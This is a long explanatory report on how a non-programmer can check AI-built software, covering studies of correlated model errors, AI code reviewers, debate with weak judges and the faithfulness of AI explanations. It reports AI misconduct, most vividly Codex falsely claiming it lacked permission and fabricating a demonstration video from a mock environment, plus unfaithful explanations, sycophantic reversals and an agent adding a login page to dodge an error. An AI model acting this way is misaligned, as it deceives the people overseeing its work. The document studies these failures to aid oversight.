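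A participant saw the target picture and the best attempt so far, and wrote an instruction in ordinary words. GPT-5 then rewrote the code. In the next round, another participant chose between the newest version and the one before it, and wrote the next instruction. Each chain ran for 15 rounds, with three chains for each of ten animals. In the AI-led chains, GPT-5 also chose between versions and wrote the instructions. Afterwards, 120 other people rated how closely each picture resembled its target. The researchers gave an AI rater a scale from 1 (completely dissimilar) to 7 (identical), and the human raters seem to have used the same one.

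Human-led and AI-led chains started out about equally good, but the human-led chains improved while the AI-led ones got worse. Over the last three rounds, the human-led pictures averaged about 2.7 and the AI-led ones about 1.7. In a further experiment, ten people each worked through whole chains alone, and their pictures also improved, so the gains did not depend on many people pooling their ideas.

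People wrote instructions of about 18 words on average, mostly saying what to change, while GPT-5 wrote about 755 words, mostly describing the animal all over again. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not stop the decline, so length was not the cause. Chains that mixed people and AI had results between those of people alone and AI alone. Their final ratings averaged 2.23 when people took three quarters of the turns, 2.02 when they took half and 1.85 when they took a quarter. None of the mixed chains improved over the rounds.

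Hu and colleagues then separated the two jobs. When people wrote the instructions and GPT-5 chose between versions, the final pictures averaged 2.88, statistically no different from the all-human chains. With the jobs reversed, they averaged 2.27. The researchers conclude that people should set the direction and can often leave evaluation to AI. The advice about evaluation needs some caution, because GPT-5 rated the finished human-led and AI-led pictures almost the same, while human raters could easily tell them apart. When choosing between versions, GPT-5 kept the newer one only 38% of the time, compared with 66% for people, so it may have helped mainly by rejecting changes.

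The size of the human lead also depends on the set-up. In the main comparison, GPT-5 read the SVG code but did not see the resulting picture. When it saw the picture instead, the human lead shrank from about 1.0 to 0.6, though the AI-led chains still did not improve over the rounds. With Claude Opus 4.5 choosing and instructing, the lead was 0.45. Newer models may well narrow it further.

The participants needed no programming knowledge because everything that counted was visible. They could compare the target and the attempt side by side and point out an ear that was wrong. The clinic manager can check her booking page in much the same way, because she knows what should happen when a patient picks a time. But an SVG of a giraffe contains no passwords that could leak, and nobody rated its code. It also has no features that a later change could break, whereas real applications tend to start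 breaking as people add features, according to Columbia DAPLab's *why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026).

### Dialogue narrows the specification gap

The alignment score measures the specification gap almost by definition, since it counts how much of what the user wants has been written down. A structured interview narrows that gap, at least for simulated users, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even the best result earned only about two-thirds of the marks. Short human corrections also narrow the gap for visible properties. If the clinic manager is going to talk to an agent anyway, she would do well to ask it to interview her one topic at a time, with options to choose from, and to ask it what could go wrong whenever she is tempted to say she doesn't care.

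Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested whether users could tell a sound program from a faulty one. Bowman and colleagues came closer to testing this. Their participants got more answers right by questioning the model, but they were also sure of many wrong ones. The manager could borrow their technique of restarting the conversation and ask the agent several times how the site stores passwords. Contradictory answers would be a good reason to worry, but consistent answers would be much weaker evidence that the passwords are safe, since they all come from the same model.

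Dialogue can still help with checking indirectly, by giving her a requirement specific enough to test. Nobody had promised her anything about backups before the interview. The document now includes a requirement that the clinic never lose more than half a day of bookings, and someone who knows how to restore a backup can check whether the system meets it.

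## Having several AI agents check one another

The clinic manager can have a second agent, perhaps one built on a different company's model, check the first one's work. This costs little and takes no programming knowledge. Reviewing agents do find real faults, but they may all miss the same ones, so it is harder to know what she should conclude when they find nothing.

### Four ways to arrange the checking

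The simplest arrangement is a review in a fresh session. When the agent has finished the booking site, the manager opens a new session, gives a second agent the code, and asks it to look for faults. The second agent reads the files, perhaps runs parts of the program, and returns a list of findings, which she passes to the first agent to fix. Both agents may run on the same model, but the second agent's prompt contains none of the first's plans and reasons, which might otherwise steer it towards approval.

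An AI critic receives a task and some code, and returns comments attached to the relevant lines. A person then deletes the comments that are wrong, adds anything missing, and decides what to change. This works only if the person can tell real faults from invented ones.

The manager can also put the same question to several models separately. She sends the code to models from three companies, asks each whether a patient can open another patient's record, and compares the replies. No model sees another's answer, so none can just agree with it. The operator of the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied used such a council for difficult decisions, as well as a reviewer in a fresh session. In a more elaborate version, each model writes its own program from the same request, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them give.

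In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. One might argue that the clinic can restore its backup and the other that it can't. Each replies to the other's arguments, and after a few rounds the judge picks a side. The judge has to recognise the sounder argument but doesn't have to find the fault. Debate should help if false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

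### The arithmetic of independent reviewers

Suppose the clinic's site is either sound or has one serious fault, and a reviewing agent misses 30% of such faults. The manager runs three reviewers and treats the site as faulty if any of them objects. If they miss faults independently, so that one reviewer's miss makes the others no more likely to miss the same fault, the chance that all three miss it is

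0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose instead that 20% of faults are invisible to all three reviewers, and that each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so testing them one at a time would show no difference. But the chance that all three miss a fault is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202, or 20.2%.

Adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot could not bring this below 20%.

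Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each one objects to 10% of sound sites, and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the three objects to a sound site is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The manager could wait for two objections before acting, which would cut false alarms to 2.8%. But then even fully independent reviewers would let through 21.6% of faults, not much better than the 30% that one reviewer misses.

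These error rates are the same as in the earlier example based on Goldman's argument about agreement among experts. The table shows how confident the manager should be if she began at even odds and every reviewer approves the site.

| Reviewers | Faults that all of them miss | Sound sites that at least one flags | Odds that an approved site is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
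| Three, independent | 2.7% | 27.1% | 27 to 1 |
| Three, with a shared blind spot | 20.2% | 27.1% | 3.6 to 1 |

If the agents share a blind spot, the second and third approvals add very little assurance, but the manager would see the same three approvals either way.

### Programs written separately still fail together

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and a vote among the versions decides each output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program without discussing it with each other.

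The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each of the students' 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, with an extra, well-tested version supplying the right answers. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas the researchers' formula gives about 126 if each version fails independently at its own rate. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

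Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. At least two handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults all involved students from both universities, so having different teachers had not prevented them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it was useless.

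Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 23 models, run through five agent systems, and had each model write a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of those 48 failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was computing the wrong circle around three points, which appeared across different agents and all three languages.

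Voting still helped, but it removed individual mistakes much more reliably than shared ones. On average, a single program failed 387 times in the million tests, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. However, one very poor program accounts for more than half of that 387, and almost any two others could outvote it. The worst trios still failed 419 times, and a trio fails only when at least two of its programs are wrong on the same test.

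A broader experiment measured how much of the benefit of majority voting is lost when programs share mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models, several of them small or old, write programs for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and combined the rest in groups of five. Majority voting raised the share of cases with no failed test from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have produced, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference than changing the model. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allows, which an owner is also least likely to try.

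The clinic manager could not easily choose among three booking sites by majority vote, because the sites would differ in many harmless ways, whereas a contest problem has one correct output. All three would also be built from the same incomplete request, so all three could lack a requirement she forgot to mention. She could more realistically ask several models about the site she already has.

### Different companies' models share mistakes

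*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

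Using models from different companies removes only a little of this overlap. After allowing for the models' accuracy, a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points in the first collection. It raised agreement by about 7 points in the second, where the researchers also allowed for features such as the models' underlying design. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the manager chooses the best available models as reviewers, they may also be the ones most likely to overlook the same things.

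In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because good models agree often simply by being right. The basic formula is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match 82% of the time by chance. If their results actually match 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. On this measure,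 models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

The researchers then had models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

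AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

These experiments involved exam questions, forecasts and small programs rather than website reviews, and none measured how often two reviewing agents overlook the same fault, so the 20% blind spot in the calculation above is only an illustration. Still, the results strongly suggest that reviewers from three companies are far from independent, and a manager who multiplied their error rates together would greatly underestimate the chance that all three miss the same fault.

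### How many faults AI reviewers catch and invent

OpenAI has tested critics on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this work as the first demonstration that such a method helps people assess realistic AI output more thoroughly. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in short programs by ChatGPT. Paid contractors first inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank higher.

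CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also invented faults and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer lists of complaints were more likely to include the real bug, but also false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments covered about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

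These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the programs, and could run the code. Those who rated the critiques also saw a description of the known bug, which made it much easier to tell whether a critique had found it. The clinic manager would have neither the programming experience nor a description of the bug. She could pass every comment to her coding agent, but then the agent would decide which faults are real.

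Reviewing agents have improved a lot since then. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. An agent reviewed each change without being told it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. Three models then judged whether any finding matched the known bug. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older.

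The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting a change, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered later. Bugs that human reviewers miss therefore seem to be harder for AI reviewers too. Results were up to 25.5% worse on one large company's private code, partly because recognising those bugs required more knowledge of the rest of the project. Agents also did worse on non-functional bugs, a category that probably overlaps heavily with the hidden properties of the manager's site.

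Yang and colleagues found that agents mostly read the code and seldom ran it. The best model executed code in fewer than 10% of its steps. Some agents also accepted misleading code comments or a misleading description of the change. This slightly weakens the case for a fresh session, because the builder's comments stay in the files after the conversation is gone. If the builder writes above the clinic's backup function that it saves every booking, a reviewing agent may take that as true.

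Using several agents on each review raised performance by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Prompting a single agent to explore the project more thoroughly raised it by 5.8% and cost only 10% more. The manager should therefore probably try asking one good reviewer to search more thoroughly before she pays for several.

Other measurements are less encouraging. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewing agents on 584 changes with known defects. The strongest agent detected about a third of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, detected 8.1%. The two benchmarks use different projects, agents and scoring rules, so the gap between their results does not show that either is wrong, but it does show that a detection rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to what share of defects a reviewer would find in the clinic's site.

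Neither benchmark can include faults that nobody has found, so the results don't reflect blind spots that people and models share. Yang and colleagues also measured only how many known bugs an agent found, not how many false alarms it raised. Many of the changes they used date from before coding agents existed, so people must have written much of that code. Detection could be lower when a model reviews code written by a model from its own family.

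There is little evidence that an AI reviews work better in a fresh session than in the original one. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, ten of which were code, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. In a fresh session with no other information, it found 27% of the errors, and about 31% of its reports matched a planted error. A single review in the original session did about as well, finding 28% of the errors, with 26% of its reports matching. A second review in the original session did worse, finding 23%, with only 21% of reports matching. Some of the unmatched reports may have described real faults that Song had not planted, but most of the reports a non-expert received would probably have been noise.

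Song first claimed that fresh sessions beat every alternative, then published a correction after finding that the records of one run were unreliable. The correction kept only the claim that a fresh session beats a second review in the same session. Starting a fresh session takes almost no effort, so the manager may as well use one, but she shouldn't expect it to improve the review much.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

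Much of the early evidence for debate came from experiments using stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could quote passages, which gave the judge facts it otherwise lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate in those experiments sometimes beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Later experiments that included mathematics and coding found smaller gains.

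With code, unlike the hidden stories, the judge can see the whole program and still not know whether it works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this situation with coding problems and visual puzzles in which the judge sees both the task and the proposed answer. It compares debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone, and concludes that debate helps. The aim is a more accurate signal for training stronger models. That is useful to AI companies, but it doesn't show that a clinic manager could judge a debate about her own site.

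*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges benefit from debate. The experiments used ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge, and did not test debate about code. Weaker models gained little as judges in most settings, and the effect varied by model. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Replacing a human judge with a cheap model could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

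Cooperation between models may also help a weak judge more than debate does. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with what they agree on. The weakest judge model did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The proposed explanation is that weak judges find an agreed chain of steps easier to follow than competing sophisticated arguments. The danger for a non-expert judge is that two models that make the same mistake would agree easily, and the judge would never hear the objection.

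### When the reviewers disagree

Suppose two reviewers approve the clinic's site and the third reports that patients can open each other's records. The manager would learn little from counting the votes. At the error rates used above, three independent reviewers would split this way on 24.3% of sound sites and 18.9% of faulty ones. If she started at even odds, she would think the site only slightly more likely to be sound than faulty.

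Looking up the answers may not help much either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, had people evaluate an AI system's answers using online research. Participants became more confident in the answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show people supervising a model successfully. They suspect that participants partly relied on a rule of answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That rule doesn't protect people on questions they can't answer, which for the manager include almost everything about her site's code.

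The manager can sometimes avoid choosing which reviewer to believe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed. She can similarly keep a change off the live site while any serious objection is unresolved. This would cause some delays, since more than a quarter of sound changes would draw an objection from at least one of three reviewers if each had a 10% false-alarm rate.

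To end a delay, she can ask the objecting agent for steps to reproduce the fault on a test copy of the site. For an objection about patients' records, those steps would probably be her test with two invented patients. If the wrong record opens, the fault is real, however many reviewers approved the site. An objection about password storage would be harder to settle this way.

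## Asking the AI to justify its work

When a reviewing agent objects to the way the clinic's site stores passwords, the manager can take the objection to the agent that built the site. She might ask why it stored them that way, whether it is sure they are safe, or whether it can show her that they are. Each question produces a different kind of evidence, and each can mislead her in a different way.

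### "Why did you do this?"

A good answer would tell the manager what a part of the site is for, and she could compare that with what the clinic needs. Suppose she notices a second login page, and the agent explains that it lets staff in when the main login fails. She can decide whether the clinic wants such a page, but she can't tell whether the agent built it for that reason. It may have added the page only to get rid of a login error, as happened in one of the applications that Deng and colleagues audited.

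Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it describes what led the model to its choice. The way coding agents work does not guarantee this. When the manager asks her question, the model writes new text based on the conversation so far, and it can produce a sensible-sounding reason for almost any code. If the agent has summarized the early part of a long session, the summary may leave out the original considerations.

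*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. One had the impression that agents are wrong about why they did something 10% of the time, and sound too confident for anyone to notice. Measuring faithfulness, or whether an explanation gives the real reason for a choice, takes an experiment that changes the supposed cause and checks whether the choice changes too. For example, a researcher can add a hint towards a wrong answer to a question. If the model's answer follows the hint but its explanation gives some other reason, the explanation is unfaithful.

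The manager could do a rough check of the agent's explanation. If the agent says that it added the second login for staff who work from home, she can give a fresh session the same request and add that nobody works from home. If the second login appears again, working from home was probably not the reason. She would have to repeat this several times, because an agent can build different things from the same request.

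It is usually better to ask for reasons before the agent starts work. One interviewed developer questions the agent's plan, asking, for example, "why do you think we need two classes?" (a class is a unit of code that bundles data with operations on it). If the reason is weak, the developer can still change the plan. It also matters less whether the stated reason is the agent's actual reason, because the developer is judging the plan on its merits. After the work is done, even an accurate account of the agent's reasons is poor evidence that the code is sound, since an agent can add a permission check to protect patients' records and still get the check wrong.

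### "Are you sure?"

Challenging an answer helps if the agent is much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose the agent is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions about the site's security. When challenged, it abandons half of its wrong answers but also 30% of its right ones. These figures are invented, but they show the problem. The share of final answers that are right is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, or 66%.

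The manager would do worse by challenging every answer and accepting whatever the agent then says than by never challenging. If the agent backs down, there is still a 71% chance that its first answer was right. If it stands firm, her confidence in that answer should rise only from 80% to about 85%.

When questioned, a model can wrongly give in to the user or wrongly stand by its own answer. The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment sometimes gave in to users' misunderstandings. In a similar experiment, Recchia and colleagues warned participants that the assistant was reluctant to contradict itself and would often fit later answers to an earlier mistake. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the rates of these errors will differ today. The manager doesn't know how often her own agent makes either error, so its reply is hard to interpret.

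The experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows that questioning an AI can correct some errors and introduce others. They had 192 people each answer four two-choice questions, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, while questioning a version of GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three right and one wrong. Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 40 of those 72 conversations, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer this time. But participants' overall accuracy was 71%, below the model's own 75%, which implies that they also ended up wrong on roughly 100 questions that the model had got right.

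Repeated challenges can also lead an agent to an answer that the user has no way to reject. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu (2026) describes asking Codex in 2025 to find which change to a program between two dates had introduced a bug. Codex named a change made after the second date, which could not have been the cause. When Luu objected, it named another that was obviously wrong, and possibly a third, before it settled on one that looked plausible. The objections were all correct, but they only ruled out wrong answers. Someone who knew less about the program would have run out of objections sooner and accepted a worse answer.

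### "Show me"

Luu then asked Codex to prove or disprove its theory. Codex replied that it had written a test that confirmed the theory. Luu wanted to see the bug in a video of the whole application running in its normal test browser. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission to do this and instead offered a video made with Playwright, a tool that operates a browser automatically. The video was convincing. It showed the feature working before the suspect change and failing after it.

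Something still seemed off, so Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the whole demonstration was fabricated. Codex had set up an artificial browser environment that imitated the bug and filmed that instead of the real application.

A demonstration supports a claim about the real software only if the conditions shown match the real ones, and with a video, the agent chooses those conditions. A video of a restored backup with every booking in place could look the same to the clinic manager whether the agent made it from a mock-up or from the live site. Luu could expose the fabrication because trying the feature by hand did not depend on anything Codex had prepared.

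Luu still considers some kind of demonstration necessary for bugs that a person will review, and finds that requiring one reduces the number of false reports a little. Having agents separately examine the video and the code behind it reduces the number further. This is one engineer's experience, but it suggests that the manager should keep asking for demonstrations, as long as she repeats the important ones herself.

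### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Several experiments have tested whether an explanation helps people notice that an AI is wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) studied 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants saw a short function, which they could assume was correct, and an AI-written assertion about it, and judged whether the assertion was right.

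One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. A faulty assertion about it looked reasonable but kept the repeats, so it rejected the correct result when, for example, the first list contained the number 1 twice and the second contained it once.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations cut the odds of a right judgement by about 42% compared with accurate ones. They also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 when participants saw no explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, but the researchers chose equal numbers of correct and faulty ones, so the result is better evidence of how well people judge assertions than of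 how often current models err.

These people could read the code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested people much more like the clinic manager, ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. They judged an AI's analyses of a television company's sales from a plain-language account of the method and results, without ever seeing the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of the basic pay.

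Participants still missed serious flaws, including many that required no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most did not notice that the AI had ignored holidays when it analyzed sudden sales peaks. They were better at spotting the AI's errors than its omissions. This is discouraging for the manager, because an explanation of how her site works would not mention backups if the agent had never set any up.

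Virk and Liu then tried clearer explanations with 18 more people. Eight of the nine people whose explanation set out the method as separate steps caught the single-price mistake, compared with four of the nine whose explanation also listed two alternative methods for each step. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, perhaps because they encouraged people to think harder, but the groups were too small to be sure.

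The quality of the explanations does not account for these failures. Virk and Liu had checked every explanation and corrected it by hand where necessary, so their participants missed flaws even when the explanation was accurate. Uncorrected explanations from older models were often poor. In one study covered by *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), half of the AI explanations of faulty code contained an incorrect statement, and a third omitted at least one logic error. Newer models probably do better.

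Explanations can also make people trust an AI more without making them better judges of it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments with AI decision aids in which explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether or not it was right. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people decided whether to accept code changes, with advice from an AI. Fuller explanations raised their trust in the AI, but trust did not predict whether they followed its recommendations. The experiment did not compare good advice with bad, so it can't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

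*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. This theory fits most of these results. A clear and complete account of the AI's reasoning may still give the reader nothing to check. The paper adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification however the AI explains itself, which limits how much any explanation can help.

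Once the steps were clear, people could catch the single-price mistake without knowing statistics, by comparing "tested $1,000" with a request that named a range. The programmers in the assertion experiment had no such shortcut, because checking an explanation against the code takes about as much work as checking the code. Effort seems to matter more generally. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations that were easy to understand made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

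The theory concerns whether to accept an answer. Explanations may still help in other ways, such as learning or working out what to ask for next.

### Research that starts from the AI's answer

If an explanation doesn't settle the matter, the manager might spend an evening reading about password storage. In the second and main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers did something similar. For each of 48 questions, they gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

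Participants finished with 74% accuracy. Even in a group that earned an extra $15 for nearly every right answer, confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers still grew. The research gave people some information about whether GPT-4 was right, since they moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones, but they did no better than if they had accepted whatever it said.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that people became surer of the final answer whenever they found support for any claim behind it. In one question, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Both translations began with the same words, which GPT-4 explained before it reached the word that differed. Someone who looked up the shared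 words and found GPT-4's translation of them correct would have learned nothing about which option was right.

The evidence for this interpretation is incomplete because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Some of the confidence may have come from web pages that would also mislead people who had not seen that answer. A separate group of ten people who researched without any AI reached almost the same accuracy, 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them.

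Half of the 106 people also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The clinic manager might well ask her agent for such a list. It didn't help in this study, where people with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert. A newer model might write better questions, but it would still be choosing what its checkers look at.

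Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer to an exam question and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. On the stories, where participants could check quotations against the text, the number of messages made no difference. Long conversations may not have caused the errors, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. But the figures give little support to the idea that accuracy on the exam questions rose because of persistent questioning. People who restarted the conversation to test the assistant's consistency were also less likely to be right, so the manager shouldn't expect too much from that technique.

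### How developers use justifications

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely have time to check everything an agent tells them. Several read the agent's plan and assume the agent followed it. Many accept code once it passes its tests, though some point out that this check is only as good as the tests. They also skim the agent's summaries of its changes to see whether the work seems to match the stated reasons.

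For a large change, one developer has the agent trace every function call and draw a diagram of how data moves through the code. The diagram shows whether the main components are in place and connected properly. A developer can check any arrow that looks wrong against the code, but the clinic manager would have no way to check the diagram.

These developers' expertise helps them less when they work with unfamiliar tools. One admitted to simply trusting the model about software libraries they had never used. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company, so they may not represent current practice elsewhere.

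*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagram that stays on screen and changes with the software. A separate AI model reads the project and draws a card for each thing the software does, with arrows showing how the parts work together. When the coding agent changes a part, its card lights up. The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to work with the diagram and a chat window, or with the chat window alone. Each developer had an agent make three successive changes to an existing program.

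Both groups completed every task and scored similarly on a test of how well they understood the results, with medians of 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without. But they seem to have understood different things. Each group earned 44 points in total, of which the graph users earned 37 for knowing how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 for the chat-only group. The chat-only group did better at locating exact pieces of code. They took about four and a half minutes longer on later tasks than on the first, while the graph users kept a steady pace. These differences are only suggestive, because each group had eight people and an AI model marked the test.

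The graph mostly helped people find their way around. They still gave 43 of their 47 instructions through chat. To understand or verify the details, they used chat, code, tests and diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code). One participant wanted to write tests that the agent could not see. All eight graph users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

Every participant had programming experience, so the experiment doesn't show how a non-expert would use such a graph. A graph of her site might help the clinic manager notice an omission, such as a missing card for backups. But a card labelled "nightly backup" would look the same whether or not anyone could restore the backup.

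### Justifications a non-expert can test

The manager can ask for justifications that she can check without relying on the agent's word. For example, the agent can predict what will happen when she does something specific, as long as the result would be different if its claim were false. To support a claim about privacy, it could predict that one of two invented patients will get an error message on opening the other's record, and she can try this on the real site instead of watching a video. Predicting that the booking page will load wouldn't help, because it could load whether or not the records were private. For the backup, the agent should predict which bookings the restored copy will contain and which recent one will be missing.

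She can even use a prediction to check how the site stores passwords, because nobody should be able to recover a long, random password from its hash. She can create an invented patient with such a password, copy the stored text if her hosting service displays the database, and ask a different AI model to recover the original. If the model returns the right password, she can tell without any expertise that the site is faulty. This test would catch the base64 "encryption" that Deng and colleagues found. A failed attempt would rule out only crude mistakes, because the site might still use encryption that a thief who also stole the key could undo.

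She can also have an agent introduce a fault on purpose. Suppose the builder claims that patients' records are private because all its tests pass. She asks an agent to work on a separate copy of the site, containing only invented patients, and remove the check that keeps records apart. She confirms by hand that one patient can now open another's record, then has the tests run again. If the tests still pass, their passing was never evidence that records are private. If they fail, and pass again once the check is restored, they can detect at least that fault. Kaufman and colleagues used a similar idea to measure how many bugs an assertion could detect.

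For claims about the outside world, the manager can ask for a source. If the agent tells her that the hosting company keeps backups for seven days, it should be able to name the company's help page, and she can open the page and find the sentence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. To avoid the trap in the Lojban question, she should look up the claim the answer depends on, here the seven days, and ignore supporting details that would be true either way. The help page covers only what the company offers, so she would have to check her account settings to find out whether the clinic's site has backups switched on.

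## A healthcare platform run by someone who could not read its code

The clinic manager is invented, but Ferris and Bonilla studied a real person in much the same position. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a platform she could not have written herself. A healthcare practice relies on it for scheduling, payroll and help with writing notes. She combined all three methods. She discussed each change with an agent before it wrote any code, had other agents review the result, and wanted evidence that the tests could catch the faults they were meant to detect.

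The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and read six months of project records, including decision logs, audit reports and incident notes. They checked her account against these records where they could. She developed her way of working by trial and error, adding new checks as failures exposed weaknesses.

### From request to release

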